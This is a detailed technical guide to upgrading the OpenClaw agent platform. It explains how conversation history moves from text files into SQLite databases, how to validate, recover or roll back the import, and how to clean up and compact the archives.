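| `dry-run` | Parses the old files and counts what it could import | No |
| `import` | Imports the history and archives the originals | Yes |
| `validate` | Compares old files with the agent database | No |

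The October documentation gives this order for a manual import, again with the Gateway off and a backup in place:

```
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite inspect --session-sqlite-all-agents
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite dry-run --session-sqlite-all-agents --json
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite import --session-sqlite-all-agents
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite inspect --session-sqlite-all-agents --json
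```

The manual route is worth the extra commands for a large or important history, because `dry-run` reports damaged transcripts and expected counts before anything moves. The manual route also helps when a previous `doctor --fix` printed so many unrelated repairs that the session results were hard to find. For a single agent with a few dozen conversations, `doctor --fix` is enough.

Without `--session-sqlite-all-agents`, these commands work only on the default agent, so the import can succeed while every other agent's history is still in text files. To process one agent at a time, such as an agent named `work`, the owner can use `--session-sqlite-agent work` instead. On v2026.8.1, the Gateway will probably refuse to start until the remaining agents' files have gone through the import too.

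The `--json` option produces a report that the owner can save. For example, adding `> ~/Backups/openclaw/dry-run.json` to the second command saves the expected counts so the owner can compare them with the final `inspect`. These reports are best kept private because session keys can contain phone numbers or account ids.

The first `inspect` may show that the history is already in SQLite, either because the updater ran Doctor or because the Gateway started and imported the files. To see the dry run first, users can install the new package directly with npm or pnpm while the Gateway is off, which should avoid both.

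`import` covers only conversations. Doctor's ordinary repairs move the other old data, including scheduled jobs and the WhatsApp login, so the owner should still run `openclaw doctor --fix` before starting the Gateway. The command also updates an agent database whose table layout is too old for the new program.

### What `validate` compares

`validate` checks old session files against the agent database:

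```
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite validate --session-sqlite-all-agents
```

In the October version, it exits with an error in any of these cases:

- a session from the old index is missing from SQLite
- the session is there but has a different session id
- entries from the old transcript are missing from SQLite or conflict with the entries there

After a successful import, `validate` may report no targets, because it looks for old files in their original locations and Doctor has moved them to the archive. This is normal if `inspect` shows the expected sessions, but a mistyped path after `--session-sqlite-store` can produce the same result. An owner who relies on the exit status of `validate` should also check how many targets the report lists.

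Old files can legitimately remain after an import. If a plugin still has to move its own data, Doctor keeps the original transcripts until the plugin has finished. In the October version, Doctor prints one warning and still exits successfully. `validate` can compare these files with SQLite, but the conversations may have continued by then.

Suppose an old transcript has 200 entries and the parent then asks about the homework. The question, the mailbox search, its result and the answer add four entries to SQLite, so the database has 204 entries while the text file still has 200, and nothing is missing. When the October version archives such a file, it records "superseded by SQLite" and the two counts.

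The September version of `validate` would have reported an error here, because it failed whenever the numbers of entries differed. On v2026.8.1, the owner should therefore run `validate` before starting the Gateway. The later version accepts extra entries, but it also checks message text, entry ids and parent links, so two transcripts with 200 entries each can still fail. It allows for headings that Doctor rewrites during an import.

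These comparisons don't cover everything in a session. For example, the documented reasons for failure don't include a wrong label or choice of model. `validate` also can't recover anything that was missing before the upgrade, which may include a transcript that someone deleted months ago but is still listed in the old index. Doctor warns about recent sessions with missing transcripts, and about a main conversation whose transcript has only one line, which suggests that OpenClaw wasn't saving its history. Running plain `openclaw doctor` before the import lets the owner see these warnings while the old files are still in place.

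### What to open by hand

After the Gateway starts, `openclaw status` shows any migration warnings from startup. The Gateway can run with reduced functions despite some of these warnings, so chat may work even if a migration failed.

The owner should then open a few conversations from each agent. It helps to include the longest one and scroll back to its first message, because the browser initially loads only the latest page. If someone rewound a conversation before the upgrade, opening it shows whether the right branch is still current. A session with its own label or model is useful for checking the settings that `validate` doesn't cover.

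The last test is to message the agent from an existing Telegram chat and ask about something said shortly before the upgrade. A correct answer in the same chat shows that OpenClaw found the old session, gave its history to the model and kept the right reply address. If the agent can't answer, the import may still have worked, since compaction may have summarized that part of the conversation. The original message should still be in the transcript.

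### An example with two agents and 120 sessions

Suppose an installation has 84 sessions for `main` and 36 for `work`, and each session has one transcript. The owner can count the entries in an old index before upgrading:

```
cd ~/.openclaw/agents
node -p "Object.keys(JSON.parse(fs.readFileSync('main/sessions/sessions.json'))).length"
```

This prints 84, and the same command with `work` in the path prints 36. The transcripts contain 30,000 entries between them, and none of them needs a repair that changes this number. The counts below are illustrative, and the labels in Doctor's reports may differ:

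| Step | `main` | `work` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the old indexes | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Sessions in SQLite at the first `inspect` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sessions that `dry-run` can import | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Transcript entries that `dry-run` can import | 21,300 | 8,700 | 30,000 |
| Sessions in SQLite after `import` | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Transcript entries in SQLite after `import` | 21,300 | 8,700 | 30,000 |
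| Old session stores that `validate` selects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcript entries after one homework question | 21,304 | 8,700 | 30,004 |

If the second `inspect` shows 84 sessions for `main` and none for `work`, the owner probably left out `--session-sqlite-all-agents`. The files for `work` should still be in their `sessions` folder, and running `import` again with that option will include them.

If `openclaw sessions` lists only 100 sessions, it has probably reached its default limit. Running it with `--limit all` should show the other 20.

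Suppose the power fails while Doctor is archiving the files for `main`, after it has moved 50 transcripts. The other 34 are still in the `sessions` folder, so no transcript has disappeared, and all 84 sessions are already in SQLite. The owner keeps the Gateway off and runs the import again. `inspect` should still show 84 sessions and 21,300 entries, because the second import takes account of the sessions the first one saved.

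The total can also be higher than 120 without anything being wrong. The October version looks for transcripts missing from the old index. If it finds an earlier part of a known session, from before someone typed `/new`, it attaches that history to the existing session. If it finds a conversation with no index entry, it can import the conversation as an archived session if it's clear which agent it belongs to. One such transcript in the `work` folder could bring the total to 121.

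An installation that no longer has an agent called `main` may show unfamiliar session keys after the import. Doctor can give the old `main` sessions to another agent if it's clear which one should have them. If two sessions would have the same key, one keeps it and the other gets a key ending in `legacy-main-conflict-1`. Only the key changes, so the owner can still open the renamed session and read its full transcript.

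## When the import fails or history is missing

When an upgrade goes wrong, the old conversations usually still exist, either in the `sessions` folder or in the migration archive. A hasty repair often puts them at more risk than the original problem. Before trying a repair, the owner should stop the Gateway and copy the whole state directory again, then leave the `sessions` folders, the agent databases and the `session-sqlite-migration-runs` folder unchanged until the cause is clear.

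The `inspect` and `validate` modes are safe to start with. In the October version, they can run while the Gateway is up, but OpenClaw warns that new messages can arrive between reads, so the counts may differ slightly.

### The Gateway won't start

The Gateway's log usually gives the reason. On Linux, the log is in the service's journal.

OpenClaw sometimes keeps the Gateway off on purpose. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1*, if Doctor rejects a global npm update, the updater restores the previous program and leaves the Gateway stopped so the owner can investigate. An update also stops before the restart if a plugin still needs the owner's consent or if old command approvals haven't all been moved.

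| What the owner sees | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The log prints a `doctor --fix` command | v2026.8.1 or v2026.8.2 has found old session files | Run the command with the Gateway off |
| The same command appears again after Doctor has run | Doctor can't read `sessions.json` | Repair or replace that file |
| Doctor can't start its maintenance | A process that the Gateway started is still running | Stop that process and run Doctor again |
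| The import succeeded, but v2026.8.1 still won't start | Doctor still has the databases open | Install v2026.8.2 or later |
| An update failed and the old version is back | Doctor rejected the new package | Fix what Doctor names, then update again |
| The Gateway rejects a database as too new | An older program is opening newer data | Reinstall the newer release |

An unreadable `sessions.json` takes the most work to fix. If the file is damaged, the Node command that counts the entries in an old index prints an error instead of a number, often with the position where it stopped reading. The simplest repair is to restore the file from the backup made before the upgrade. A text editor is enough for a small mistake, such as a missing bracket.

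If there is no good copy of the index, the transcripts may be enough to recover the sessions. In the October version, Doctor can recover a `sessions` folder that has no index, because each transcript starts with a header that identifies its session. The owner could therefore move the damaged index out of the state directory and run `doctor --fix`. OpenClaw doesn't list this as a repair for a damaged index, so it's best tried only after the other two have failed. The conversations would probably come back as archived sessions without their labels, choice of model or reply addresses, which were stored in the index.

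Agent databases at schema 17 had a separate problem. OpenClaw v2026.8.2 added a repair for supported databases, and v2026.9.1 changed the repair to undo the whole attempt if the migration is rejected. Anyone who sees schema 17 in an error message should install v2026.9.1 or later before running Doctor again.

Since v2026.9.1, the Gateway can also start with reduced functions when a migration warning doesn't affect data it needs. Previously, the system's service manager could restart it indefinitely. The owner can now open OpenClaw, read the warning and run Doctor.

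### Conversations are missing

If every conversation is missing, OpenClaw is probably looking in the wrong state directory. The terminal and the Gateway service can use different directories, for example when only one has `OPENCLAW_STATE_DIR` set. According to OpenClaw's documentation of 8 September, when Doctor can't reach a local Gateway, it compares the two directories and prints both paths if they differ. The fix is to rerun Doctor with the service's `OPENCLAW_STATE_DIR` and `OPENCLAW_CONFIG_PATH` values.

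A state directory on an in-memory disk is a worse problem, because a restart of the machine erases everything in it. Doctor warns about this on Linux, but it doesn't warn about a Docker container that keeps its data in its own writable layer. That data survives a restart of the machine but is lost when the container is removed, as people normally do to install a new image. In both cases, only a backup can restore the lost conversations.

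If only some conversations are missing, they may have been imported as archived sessions. Since v2026.9.2, the search in the browser app's Sessions view has included archived conversations and those the view hasn't loaded yet, according to the release notes. It covers names, models and other details, but not message text.

If the old index doesn't list a transcript, Doctor uses the header inside the file to identify it during import, so a renamed transcript keeps its identity and causes only a warning about the name. Earlier versions of the importer sometimes moved such files to the archive without importing them. Rerunning the manual `import` for all agents with the October version, while the Gateway is off, can recover them.

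Doctor records what it has recovered this way, so a later run doesn't bring back a conversation that someone has since deleted.

Two files can also have the same session id in their headers but different endings. This can happen if the owner copied the homework transcript to a second computer, continued the conversation there and later copied the file back under another name. Doctor keeps the files apart in a protected part of the archive and reports the conflict. It doesn't merge them, because it can't determine which ending belongs to the conversation. The owner has to compare the files and decide, keeping the originals and manifests in place, and then run `doctor --fix` again.

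If repeated imports have archived several copies of one transcript, Doctor treats those with the same original path, size and SHA-256 hash as one file and keeps a single original.

Some history can be missing from a database that otherwise works. OpenClaw fixed one cause in v2026.9.1, when it gave the startup checks in `BOOT.md` their own temporary session. The fix implies that these checks could previously overwrite retained history. A stored transcript can also lack its header. In that case, `doctor --fix` adds a new one and rebuilds the lists that depend on the transcript, without changing the ids or times of existing entries.

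### Originals that someone changed or deleted

Doctor keeps an import receipt that records the original files' sizes and hashes and which database they went into. It uses the receipt to decide whether a missing or altered original matters.

If someone deletes an old transcript to save space while a plugin still needs it, Doctor in the October version writes out the stored conversation as JSONL again and compares the beginning with the length and hash in the receipt. If they match exactly, the database has everything that was in the file, and Doctor resolves the issue with a warning. Messages added later don't affect the result.

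This test can fail even when the conversation is complete. If Doctor repaired the transcript during the import, the stored text differs from the original, so the hashes don't match. The owner then has to restore the file from a backup to the path Doctor reports and run `recover`.

If a transcript file is empty, Doctor looks beside it for backups with names like `.jsonl.bak-<pid>-<timestamp>` and compares the largest with the database. It adds any entries missing from the end of the stored transcript. It archives the empty file only if the database covers every backup. If there are no backups, a conversation already in the database can be enough to show that the empty file is out of date.

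After an agent database is restored from a backup, the receipt may also no longer match, because it refers to the previous database file. `recover` compares the retained transcripts with the restored database before updating the receipt. If they don't match, it sets the receipt aside and checks the old files for missing history.

A conversation can't be recovered if its only copy was in an archive that someone deleted. Doctor keeps a warning about it but doesn't block other repairs.

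### A transcript of 400 events and a database with 460

An old transcript may appear in the `sessions` folder after the import, perhaps because someone copied it back from a backup. Suppose the file has 400 events (OpenClaw's term for the records in a transcript), and the agent database has 460 for the same session because the conversation continued after the upgrade.

Doctor looks for each of the 400 old events in the database and compares its id and contents. If all of them match, the database already has everything in the file, so Doctor moves the file to the archive and records `superseded by SQLite (400 of 460 events present)`. The first number is the count in the old file and the second is the count in the database, so the message does not mean that 60 events are missing.

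If event 212 is missing from the database but events 211 and 213 are there, Doctor reports a conflict, names event 212 and leaves the file where it is, even if the database still has 460 events.

| Comparison with the 400 old events | Result |
|---|---|
| The database has all 400, plus 60 newer ones | Superseded; Doctor archives the file |
| The database has only the first 380 | Doctor imports the last 20, then checks again |
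| The database has 460 events but lacks event 212 | Conflict; the file stays in place |
| The database has event 212 with different text | Conflict; the file stays in place |

Doctor can add events missing from the end because they continue the stored conversation. A gap in the middle is harder to explain because someone may have edited one of the copies, or the database may have lost an event. Each event also records the one before it as its parent.

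To settle a conflict, the owner compares the named event with a verified backup. If the old file is wrong, the owner can put a corrected copy at the same path and run `recover` again. If the database is wrong, the fix is harder because OpenClaw doesn't appear to document a way to insert one event into the middle of a stored transcript. The old file is then the only complete record and should stay in the backup.

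### A warning comes back after every check

If a repeated warning names a plugin, the import is probably complete and the plugin still has its own data to move. The owner can check this with `inspect`, which should show the expected sessions. Updating the plugin and letting it finish its migration should clear the warning, and `recover` isn't necessary. If nobody uses the plugin any more, disabling or uninstalling it lets the next `doctor --fix` release the old files. The warning continues if the plugin is enabled but temporarily unavailable.

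The code `historical_transcript_deferred` often means that an archived `sessions.json` no longer matches its receipt. Editing the archive, copying it to another disk or restoring it from a backup can cause this. In v2026.9.5, OpenClaw added the search that checks these older receipts, so an owner may first see the warning long after the archive changed, following an update that didn't cause the mismatch.

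If all the expected conversations are visible, this warning needs no action. It doesn't mean the database is corrupt, and it isn't a reason to return to an older release. `doctor --fix` won't clear it, and deleting or editing the receipt to silence the warning could make later recovery impossible.

`recover` can repair one case, where the owner has put an identical copy of the index back at its recorded path. It can accept the copy and record its new inode. The modification time still has to match, so the copy should come from `cp -p` or another tool that preserves times. The copy also has to be on the original volume, because `recover` doesn't accept a changed device number for a copied file, although Doctor accepts one after someone remounts a disk.

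Doctor shows at most five examples of these historical warnings in its summary. The `dry-run` command for all agents, with `--json`, lists every one.

`openclaw update status` checks recorded warnings against the current files and leaves out any that no longer apply, so running it is a good way to see whether a repair worked.

Before v2026.9.1, a bug in OpenClaw could make Doctor report transcript corruption in a healthy installation if the heartbeat timer had left files behind. That release also fixed an error that stopped an import when an old transcript contained identical events.

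### What `recover` does after a failed import

The `recover` mode is for an import that failed after it had started moving files. Suppose the owner imported `main` successfully and then imported `work` separately, but that import failed after Doctor had archived 20 of its 36 transcripts:

```
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite recover --session-sqlite-agent work
```

Doctor finds the latest manifest of a failed import and moves back only the files listed there. It returns the 20 transcripts to the `sessions` folder for `work` and leaves the archive for `main` unchanged. Doctor then compares the restored files with the agent database and reports any remaining problems. If there are none, the owner can run `openclaw doctor --fix` to try the import again.

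The command must cover the same agents as the failed import. Without an option, it checks only the default agent and could miss the failure in `work`. Running `recover` again after it has succeeded is harmless.

If problems remain, Doctor writes two reports, with names ending in `.failure.md` and `.failure.json`. They give the import's id, the time of the failure, the affected database and the error. They also list current problems separately from those recorded during the failed import, some of which may no longer apply.

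With `--github-issue`, Doctor can publish the report as an issue in the OpenClaw project on GitHub. It asks for confirmation first, unless the owner adds `--yes`. The issue leaves out:

- the text of conversations
- passwords, keys and other secrets
- the raw environment variables
- long sections of the configuration

OpenClaw's list doesn't include session keys, which can identify people, so it's worth reading the `.failure.md` file before agreeing to publish anything. If GitHub's reply leaves it unclear whether the issue was created, Doctor keeps a marker and checks later instead of sending the issue again, so it can't create a duplicate.

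### OpenClaw reports a corrupt database

SQLite usually reports a damaged file with the message "database disk image is malformed". The message "database is locked" means only that another program is using the database.

When there is no failed import to restore, `recover` examines the agent databases. It first makes a temporary copy of each database with its write-ahead log and other companion files. SQLite may finish or undo interrupted writes when it opens a database after a crash, so `recover` opens the copy to leave the original files unchanged.

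Doctor then runs three SQLite checks on the copy. `quick_check` looks for damage to the file's structure, `integrity_check` also compares the tables with their indexes, and `foreign_key_check` looks for rows that refer to missing rows. What happens next depends on the damage:

| What Doctor finds | What it does to the original |
|---|---|
| Damage to an index that OpenClaw needs | Tries to repair the index in place |
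| A wrong schema version or owner, or a disk error | Leaves the database alone and prints a diagnosis |
| Other confirmed damage | Renames the database and all its companion files |
| Companion files without their database | Renames those files |

An index here is a sorted lookup list inside the database, not `sessions.json`. SQLite can rebuild it from the table, so a damaged index doesn't have to mean lost messages. Doctor checks the schema version and the database's owner before attempting the repair, and leaves the database in place if the repair fails.

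For more serious damage, Doctor adds the same `.corrupt-<timestamp>` suffix to every file in the set. If one rename fails, it reverses the others so that the database and its write-ahead log stay together. Once the files are renamed, the agent has no usable database, and its conversations and logins are missing from OpenClaw until the owner restores them.

A verified backup made after the upgrade is the best replacement. Without one, the original transcripts in the migration archive can supply conversations up to the day of the import, if the owner hasn't removed them. The `.recover` command in SQLite's command-line tool can also extract readable rows from a damaged file, and is safest to run on a copy. The result may be good enough for reading old messages even if OpenClaw won't accept it as a database.

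These checks can't find every kind of lost data. An integrity check would probably pass a message that had been cut short, because it is still a valid row. OpenClaw *v2026.9.3* began requiring Node builds that don't cut off text stored in SQLite, which excludes some older systems, including macOS 11 to 13.4 and the official installation for 32-bit ARM Linux. An owner who finds that messages from before the upgrade end abruptly can compare them with the archived transcripts.

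### How often upgrades went wrong

Rudolph wrote in the version 2.0 announcement that the team had taken extra time to make the release work for existing installations. The next release, v2026.8.2, still included fixes for databases at schema 17 and for updates with an unfinished session migration. OpenClaw cites issues #134163 and #134206 alongside those fixes in the release notes.

OpenClaw lists 41 bug fixes in two sections of the v2026.9.1 release notes, on preserving data through updates and repairing older data. Only a few concern conversations, including fixes for the false corruption warnings and for the identical events that blocked an import. Many of the others concern plugins, logins, scheduled jobs and agent lists. The rest of the upgrade may therefore have caused users of early 2.0 releases more trouble than moving their conversations did.

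In v2026.9.2, setup began checking where the installed Gateway keeps its data before writing settings, but the developers noted that the upgrade report that prompted the change, #138342, was still unresolved.

At least one user has also reported a successful upgrade. ClawBeat's *Migrating OpenClaw from Helm to Kustomize Without Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the user's Medium post, describes a move from release 2026.4.8 to 2026.9.2 on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. The main difficulties came from Kubernetes, where the user had to keep the same storage volume while replacing the old deployment and prevent the new one from overwriting existing settings when it first started. This second-hand account of one installation is weak evidence about the import itself.

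A failure rate can't be calculated from these reports because neither the number of people who upgraded nor the number of failed imports appears to be public. People whose upgrade worked have little reason to write about it, and a single GitHub issue may describe a fault that affected one person or hundreds. Developers also find faults through their own testing, so a fix in the release notes doesn't necessarily mean that any user lost access to a conversation.

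## Returning to an older release and removing the old files

Returning to a file-backed release does not keep the conversations people have had since the upgrade, whichever route is used. Returning to an older release that also uses SQLite keeps all of them, but works only if that release can read the newer one's databases.

| Way back | What it recovers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the archived legacy files | The old indexes and transcripts, as they were at the upgrade | All later messages; logins, jobs and settings have to come from a backup |
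| Restoring the full backup from before the upgrade | The whole installation, as it was at the upgrade | Everything that changed afterwards |
| Stepping back between SQLite releases | Nothing needs recovering, because the databases stay in place | The newer release's features and sometimes a little of their data |

### Going back to a file-backed release

The archived files have to return to their old places before the owner installs the older program, because the restore mode is part of the newer one:

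```
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite restore --session-sqlite-all-agents
```

Doctor reads the migration manifests and moves each archived file back to its original path, without changing the SQLite databases. If another file is already at that path, Doctor leaves the existing file in place and reports a conflict. OpenClaw fixed a bug in this protection in v2026.8.2, so anyone still on v2026.8.1 should update before restoring. If several imports archived different versions of the same transcript, Doctor stops before moving anything. Identical copies don't stop the restore.

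Returning to v2026.7.1 after the migration also requires restoring the old databases from a backup made before the upgrade. According to OpenClaw's troubleshooting page, releases up to and including v2026.7.1 support only schema 1, and v2026.7.1 won't start if it finds the migrated databases.

An owner who made a full copy of the state directory can skip the restore mode, because the copy already contains the transcripts. With the default paths and an npm installation, the return looks like this:

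```
openclaw gateway stop
mv ~/.openclaw ~/.openclaw-sqlite
tar -xzf ~/Backups/openclaw/full-copy.tar.gz -C ~
npm install -g openclaw@2026.7.1
openclaw --version
openclaw gateway start
```

The second command keeps the newer data in a separate folder. npm installs the old program because `openclaw update` rejects a release that can't open the current databases. If automatic updates are on, the Gateway's environment also needs `OPENCLAW_NO_AUTO_UPDATE=1`, or an automatic update may reinstall the newer release.

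The restore mode is most useful to someone who has only the standard backup, which leaves out the transcripts. After running it, they can move the state directory aside, rebuild the old one from the backup and copy each agent's restored `sessions` folder into it. The restored files and the backup can be used together because both date from the upgrade. OpenClaw warns against mixing databases or configuration from before the upgrade with databases from after it.

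If there is no backup, the older release can still run with `OPENCLAW_STATE_DIR` set to an empty folder. It starts with no conversations, logins or jobs, and the migrated data stays untouched. Copying the restored `sessions` folders there might bring the conversations back, but OpenClaw doesn't document this. An old index can also contain full paths to transcripts in the original folder.

Restoring a backup can also make jobs run again. If a one-off job sent an email on day 5, the database from day 0 may still list the job as waiting, and the old release could send the email a second time. The owner should check the scheduled jobs as soon as the old release is running.

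### An upgrade on day 0 and a return on day 10

Suppose the installation with 120 sessions moves to version 2.0 on day 0. By day 10 the user has started 15 more sessions and continued some of the old ones. The user then goes back to v2026.7.1 using the full copy, starts five sessions there and upgrades again on day 20.

| Day | Event | Sessions in the old files | Sessions in SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|
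| 0 | The upgrade imports the history | 120, archived | 120 |
| 10 | The user has started 15 sessions | 120, archived | 135 |
| 10 | The user returns to v2026.7.1 | 120, in use | 135, in the folder set aside |
| 20 | The user has started 5 sessions on v2026.7.1 | 125, in use | 135, in the folder set aside |

On day 10 the older release shows the original 120 sessions and none of the 15 newer ones. The original conversations also end at day 0. If the homework chat had 200 entries at the upgrade and 204 by day 10, the agent on v2026.7.1 loads only the first 200, without the last question. Before going back, the user can save the newer conversations as web pages with `/export-session`, which at least keeps them readable.

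If the user runs the second upgrade on the folder that v2026.7.1 has been using, Doctor imports that folder's 125 sessions into new tables. The other 15 are still in `~/.openclaw-sqlite`, where OpenClaw doesn't look for them.

To get all 140, the user must combine both sets. With the Gateway off and both folders backed up, the user makes the SQLite folder the active state directory again and puts the old release's session files in its `sessions` folders. `dry-run` then shows what Doctor would import. According to OpenClaw, importing an unchanged restored index doesn't overwrite newer labels, activity times or the current session id in SQLite. The 120 original sessions should therefore stay as they were on day 10, and the import should add the five sessions that exist only in files.

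Conversations that gained new entries in both SQLite and the old file are harder to import. Suppose the homework chat has 204 entries in SQLite and 210 in the old file, but only the first 200 match. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't cover this case. Doctor might add the missing entries, or it might report a conflict and leave the file in place. The user can probably avoid this by typing `/new` in each continuing chat right after returning to the older release. The chat then gets a new session id and a separate transcript, which Doctor can import without joining it to the old one.

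### Schema versions and exit status 78

Each database stores its schema version in both SQLite's `user_version` field and the `schema_meta` table. OpenClaw's *Versioning contract* allows migrations only to newer schema versions. A newer program updates an older database when opening it, but an older program will not open a newer database.

The refusal protects the data. Agent schema 20, for example, introduced cold storage for transcripts. A program written for schema 19 would find no rows for the transcripts stored there and would treat them as missing.

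When the shared-state database is too new, the Gateway exits with status 78 so that the service manager doesn't keep restarting it. The Linux service that OpenClaw generates doesn't restart after status 78. On macOS, the Gateway also disables its own automatic restart. According to OpenClaw's most recent documentation, an incompatible database for a secondary agent blocks only that agent's sessions, and the rest of the Gateway can run.

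Running `openclaw doctor --fix` with the older version can't fix this error. The owner has to reinstall a version that supports the database or restore a matching backup. The error message gives the folder of the installation that produced it, which helps when a computer has two copies of OpenClaw and the service is running the wrong one.

Changing the version numbers by hand doesn't help either, because the tables keep their new layout. OpenClaw's documentation for the July betas described a manual downgrade as an unsupported last resort. Its example went from agent schema 11 to 9 by deleting four tables and three columns, then lowering both version numbers. The deletions discarded messages still being delivered. The current documentation tells owners not to reverse migrations with SQL at all, so anyone who finds the old instructions shouldn't follow them.

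### Stepping back between SQLite releases

Both databases have to be compatible with the older release. The two histories, for the agent databases and in OpenClaw's *State schema history* for the shared one, give these versions:

| Release | Agent schema | Shared-state schema |
|---|---|---|
| v2026.6.1 to v2026.7.1 | 1 | 1 |
| v2026.8.1 to v2026.9.2 | 19 | 15 |
| v2026.9.3 | 19 | 16 |
| v2026.9.4 | 19 | 17 |
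| v2026.9.5 | 21 | 17 |
| v2026.9.6 | 23 | 18 |
| v2026.9.7 to v2026.9.9 | 24 | 19 |

An owner can therefore go from v2026.9.2 to v2026.8.2, or from v2026.9.9 to v2026.9.7. Going from v2026.9.4 to v2026.9.3 needs a backup because the shared-state database changed, even though the agent databases have the same version in both releases. Each release from v2026.9.3 to v2026.9.7 raised at least one of the database version numbers, so an owner who updated regularly in September needed a backup to go back from any of them to the release before it.

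For a compatible release, the updater can do the work:

```
openclaw update --tag 2026.9.7 --dry-run
openclaw update --tag 2026.9.7
```

It checks the databases, asks for confirmation, restarts the service and verifies the running version. All conversations remain, including those from the newer release.

The updater can also automatically return to the previous release if a new one fails its checks after installation. It restores the previous program and configuration if the schema versions haven't changed. If a migration has already changed a database, it usually stops with `state-migrated-no-rollback`. Newer updaters can also restore database snapshots, but only if the Gateway was stopped when they took them, the new version never started, and nothing has written to the databases since then.

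Two releases with the same schema numbers can still have different tables. OpenClaw's developers may add a table without raising the version, because older releases ignore tables they don't use. They may also add a column if it can be empty and has no default value or constraints. Message reactions, for example, are stored in their own table, `session_reactions`. If the owner goes back to a release that doesn't support reactions, they disappear from the browser app until the owner installs one that does.

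Some of these additions can cause problems. Newer releases let a person's profile link to several GitHub accounts, while older ones support only one and can discard the extra links. Updating again doesn't restore them. v2026.8.2 also added a column to agent schema 19 that some development builds using the same schema reject. A verified backup is therefore sensible even when the schema numbers match.

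### Why updates from 2026.9.2 needed a guard

Release 2026.9.2 began recording each update in the shared-state database. Its updater ran the new release's Doctor, then reopened the database with the old code to record the result. If Doctor had raised the schema version, the old code would reject the database and the update would fail near its end.

The first version of the guard avoided the problem by stopping early. According to OpenClaw, the new Doctor checked whether an update driven by 2026.9.2 was in progress. If that update would raise a schema version, Doctor exited with `update-schema-bump-unfenced`, printed commands for a manual update, and left the databases and configuration unchanged.

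The later version lets most of these updates continue. Doctor changes the shared-state tables but leaves the old version number in place until the old updater has finished. Suppose an update starts at 14:00:

```
14:03  Doctor changes the tables and records their real version separately
14:06  The old updater opens the database and records that it has finished
14:11  The new Gateway publishes the new version number
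```

The five-minute wait gives the old updater time to finish its last reads. If an update still looks unfinished but hasn't recorded anything for more than 30 minutes, the Gateway treats it as abandoned and publishes the number anyway. During the wait, an older program could treat the database as one it supports, so OpenClaw warns that the old number doesn't make it safe to return to an older release.

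This delay applies only to the shared-state database. For agent databases, Doctor first tries the migration on private copies. It changes the originals only after the old updater has installed the new program and Doctor has made a verified backup.

Updates from other releases don't need the guard. Version 2026.9.1 has no update record to reopen, and from 2026.9.3 onwards the updater leaves the final steps to the new program.

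### When to delete the archived originals

The archived indexes and transcripts stay on disk until someone removes them. Since v2026.8.2, `openclaw update cleanup` has done this:

```
openclaw update cleanup --dry-run
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw update cleanup
openclaw gateway start
```

The first command lists what the cleanup would delete and can run while the Gateway is up. The actual cleanup requires stopping the Gateway and every other program that reads the databases, because even reading them can change SQLite's companion files and make the cleanup's checks fail. The cleanup leaves the conversations in SQLite and the owner's own backups unchanged.

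The deletion is permanent. The restore mode can't recreate the files and reports that someone removed them on purpose. The owner also loses the local originals that could fill gaps in the imported history or replace a damaged database.

It makes sense to keep the archive of old files until the conversations have passed the post-import checks and Doctor has no unresolved warnings about old transcripts. Before deleting it, the owner should also have a verified backup of the new databases and, preferably, the full pre-upgrade copy on another drive. Without that full copy, the archive may be the only record of what the old files contained.

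The archive becomes less useful for going back as time passes. The user in the example would lose 15 sessions by going back on day 10. After three months at the same rate, the loss would be about 135 sessions, more than the whole original history, so few people would go back. An owner with plenty of disk space can reasonably keep the originals for a month or two and through at least one further update. If 4 GB of old transcripts is filling the disk, the owner can delete them earlier after moving a tested full copy to an external drive.

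Privacy can be a reason to remove the old files sooner. Deleting an imported conversation in OpenClaw removes it from the database, but its original transcript can remain in the archive as readable text. The full copy contains the same text, so an owner who needs the conversation gone has to remove it from both the archive and the full copy.

Using the cleanup command is better than deleting the archive folder by hand. The command checks which files are eligible for deletion and keeps the manifests that the remaining files need. It also keeps conflicting transcripts that Doctor has set aside for the owner to examine. If a cleanup stops halfway, the owner can run it again.

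### Why deleting conversations doesn't shrink the database

SQLite divides a database file into pages, usually 4 KB each. When someone deletes a conversation, SQLite marks the emptied pages as free and keeps them for new data. If the owner of a 5 GB agent database deletes 2 GB of sessions, the file stays at 5 GB, but roughly the next 2 GB of messages can go into the free pages without making it larger.

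Compaction gives the free space back to the disk. OpenClaw has separate commands for the agent databases and the shared-state database:

```
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw backup create --verify
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite compact --session-sqlite-all-agents
openclaw doctor --state-sqlite compact
openclaw gateway start
```

Doctor merges the write-ahead log into each database and then runs SQLite's `VACUUM`, which rebuilds the database without the free pages and any remnants of deleted messages. This doesn't delete current conversations or change how long OpenClaw keeps them. Doctor reports the file sizes before and after.

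`VACUUM` can need free space of up to twice the size of the database while it runs, or 10 GB in this example, so an owner who waits until the disk is full may be unable to compact the database. Deleting the archived originals first can help, because they are ordinary files and deleting them frees space immediately.

Databases can also return free pages gradually if SQLite's `auto_vacuum` setting is `INCREMENTAL`. Older OpenClaw databases may have it set to `NONE`. A plain `VACUUM` shrinks such a file once but doesn't change the setting, so pages freed by later deletions stay in the file. OpenClaw's compact commands also change the setting to `INCREMENTAL`, so routine maintenance can release those pages. Newer updates change the setting automatically if there is enough disk space.

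Gradual cleanup removes only completely empty pages. If a deletion leaves many pages half full, the file stays larger than necessary until the next full compaction. Full compaction is worth the downtime after a large deletion, but it saves very little if the agent will soon fill the space with new conversations.
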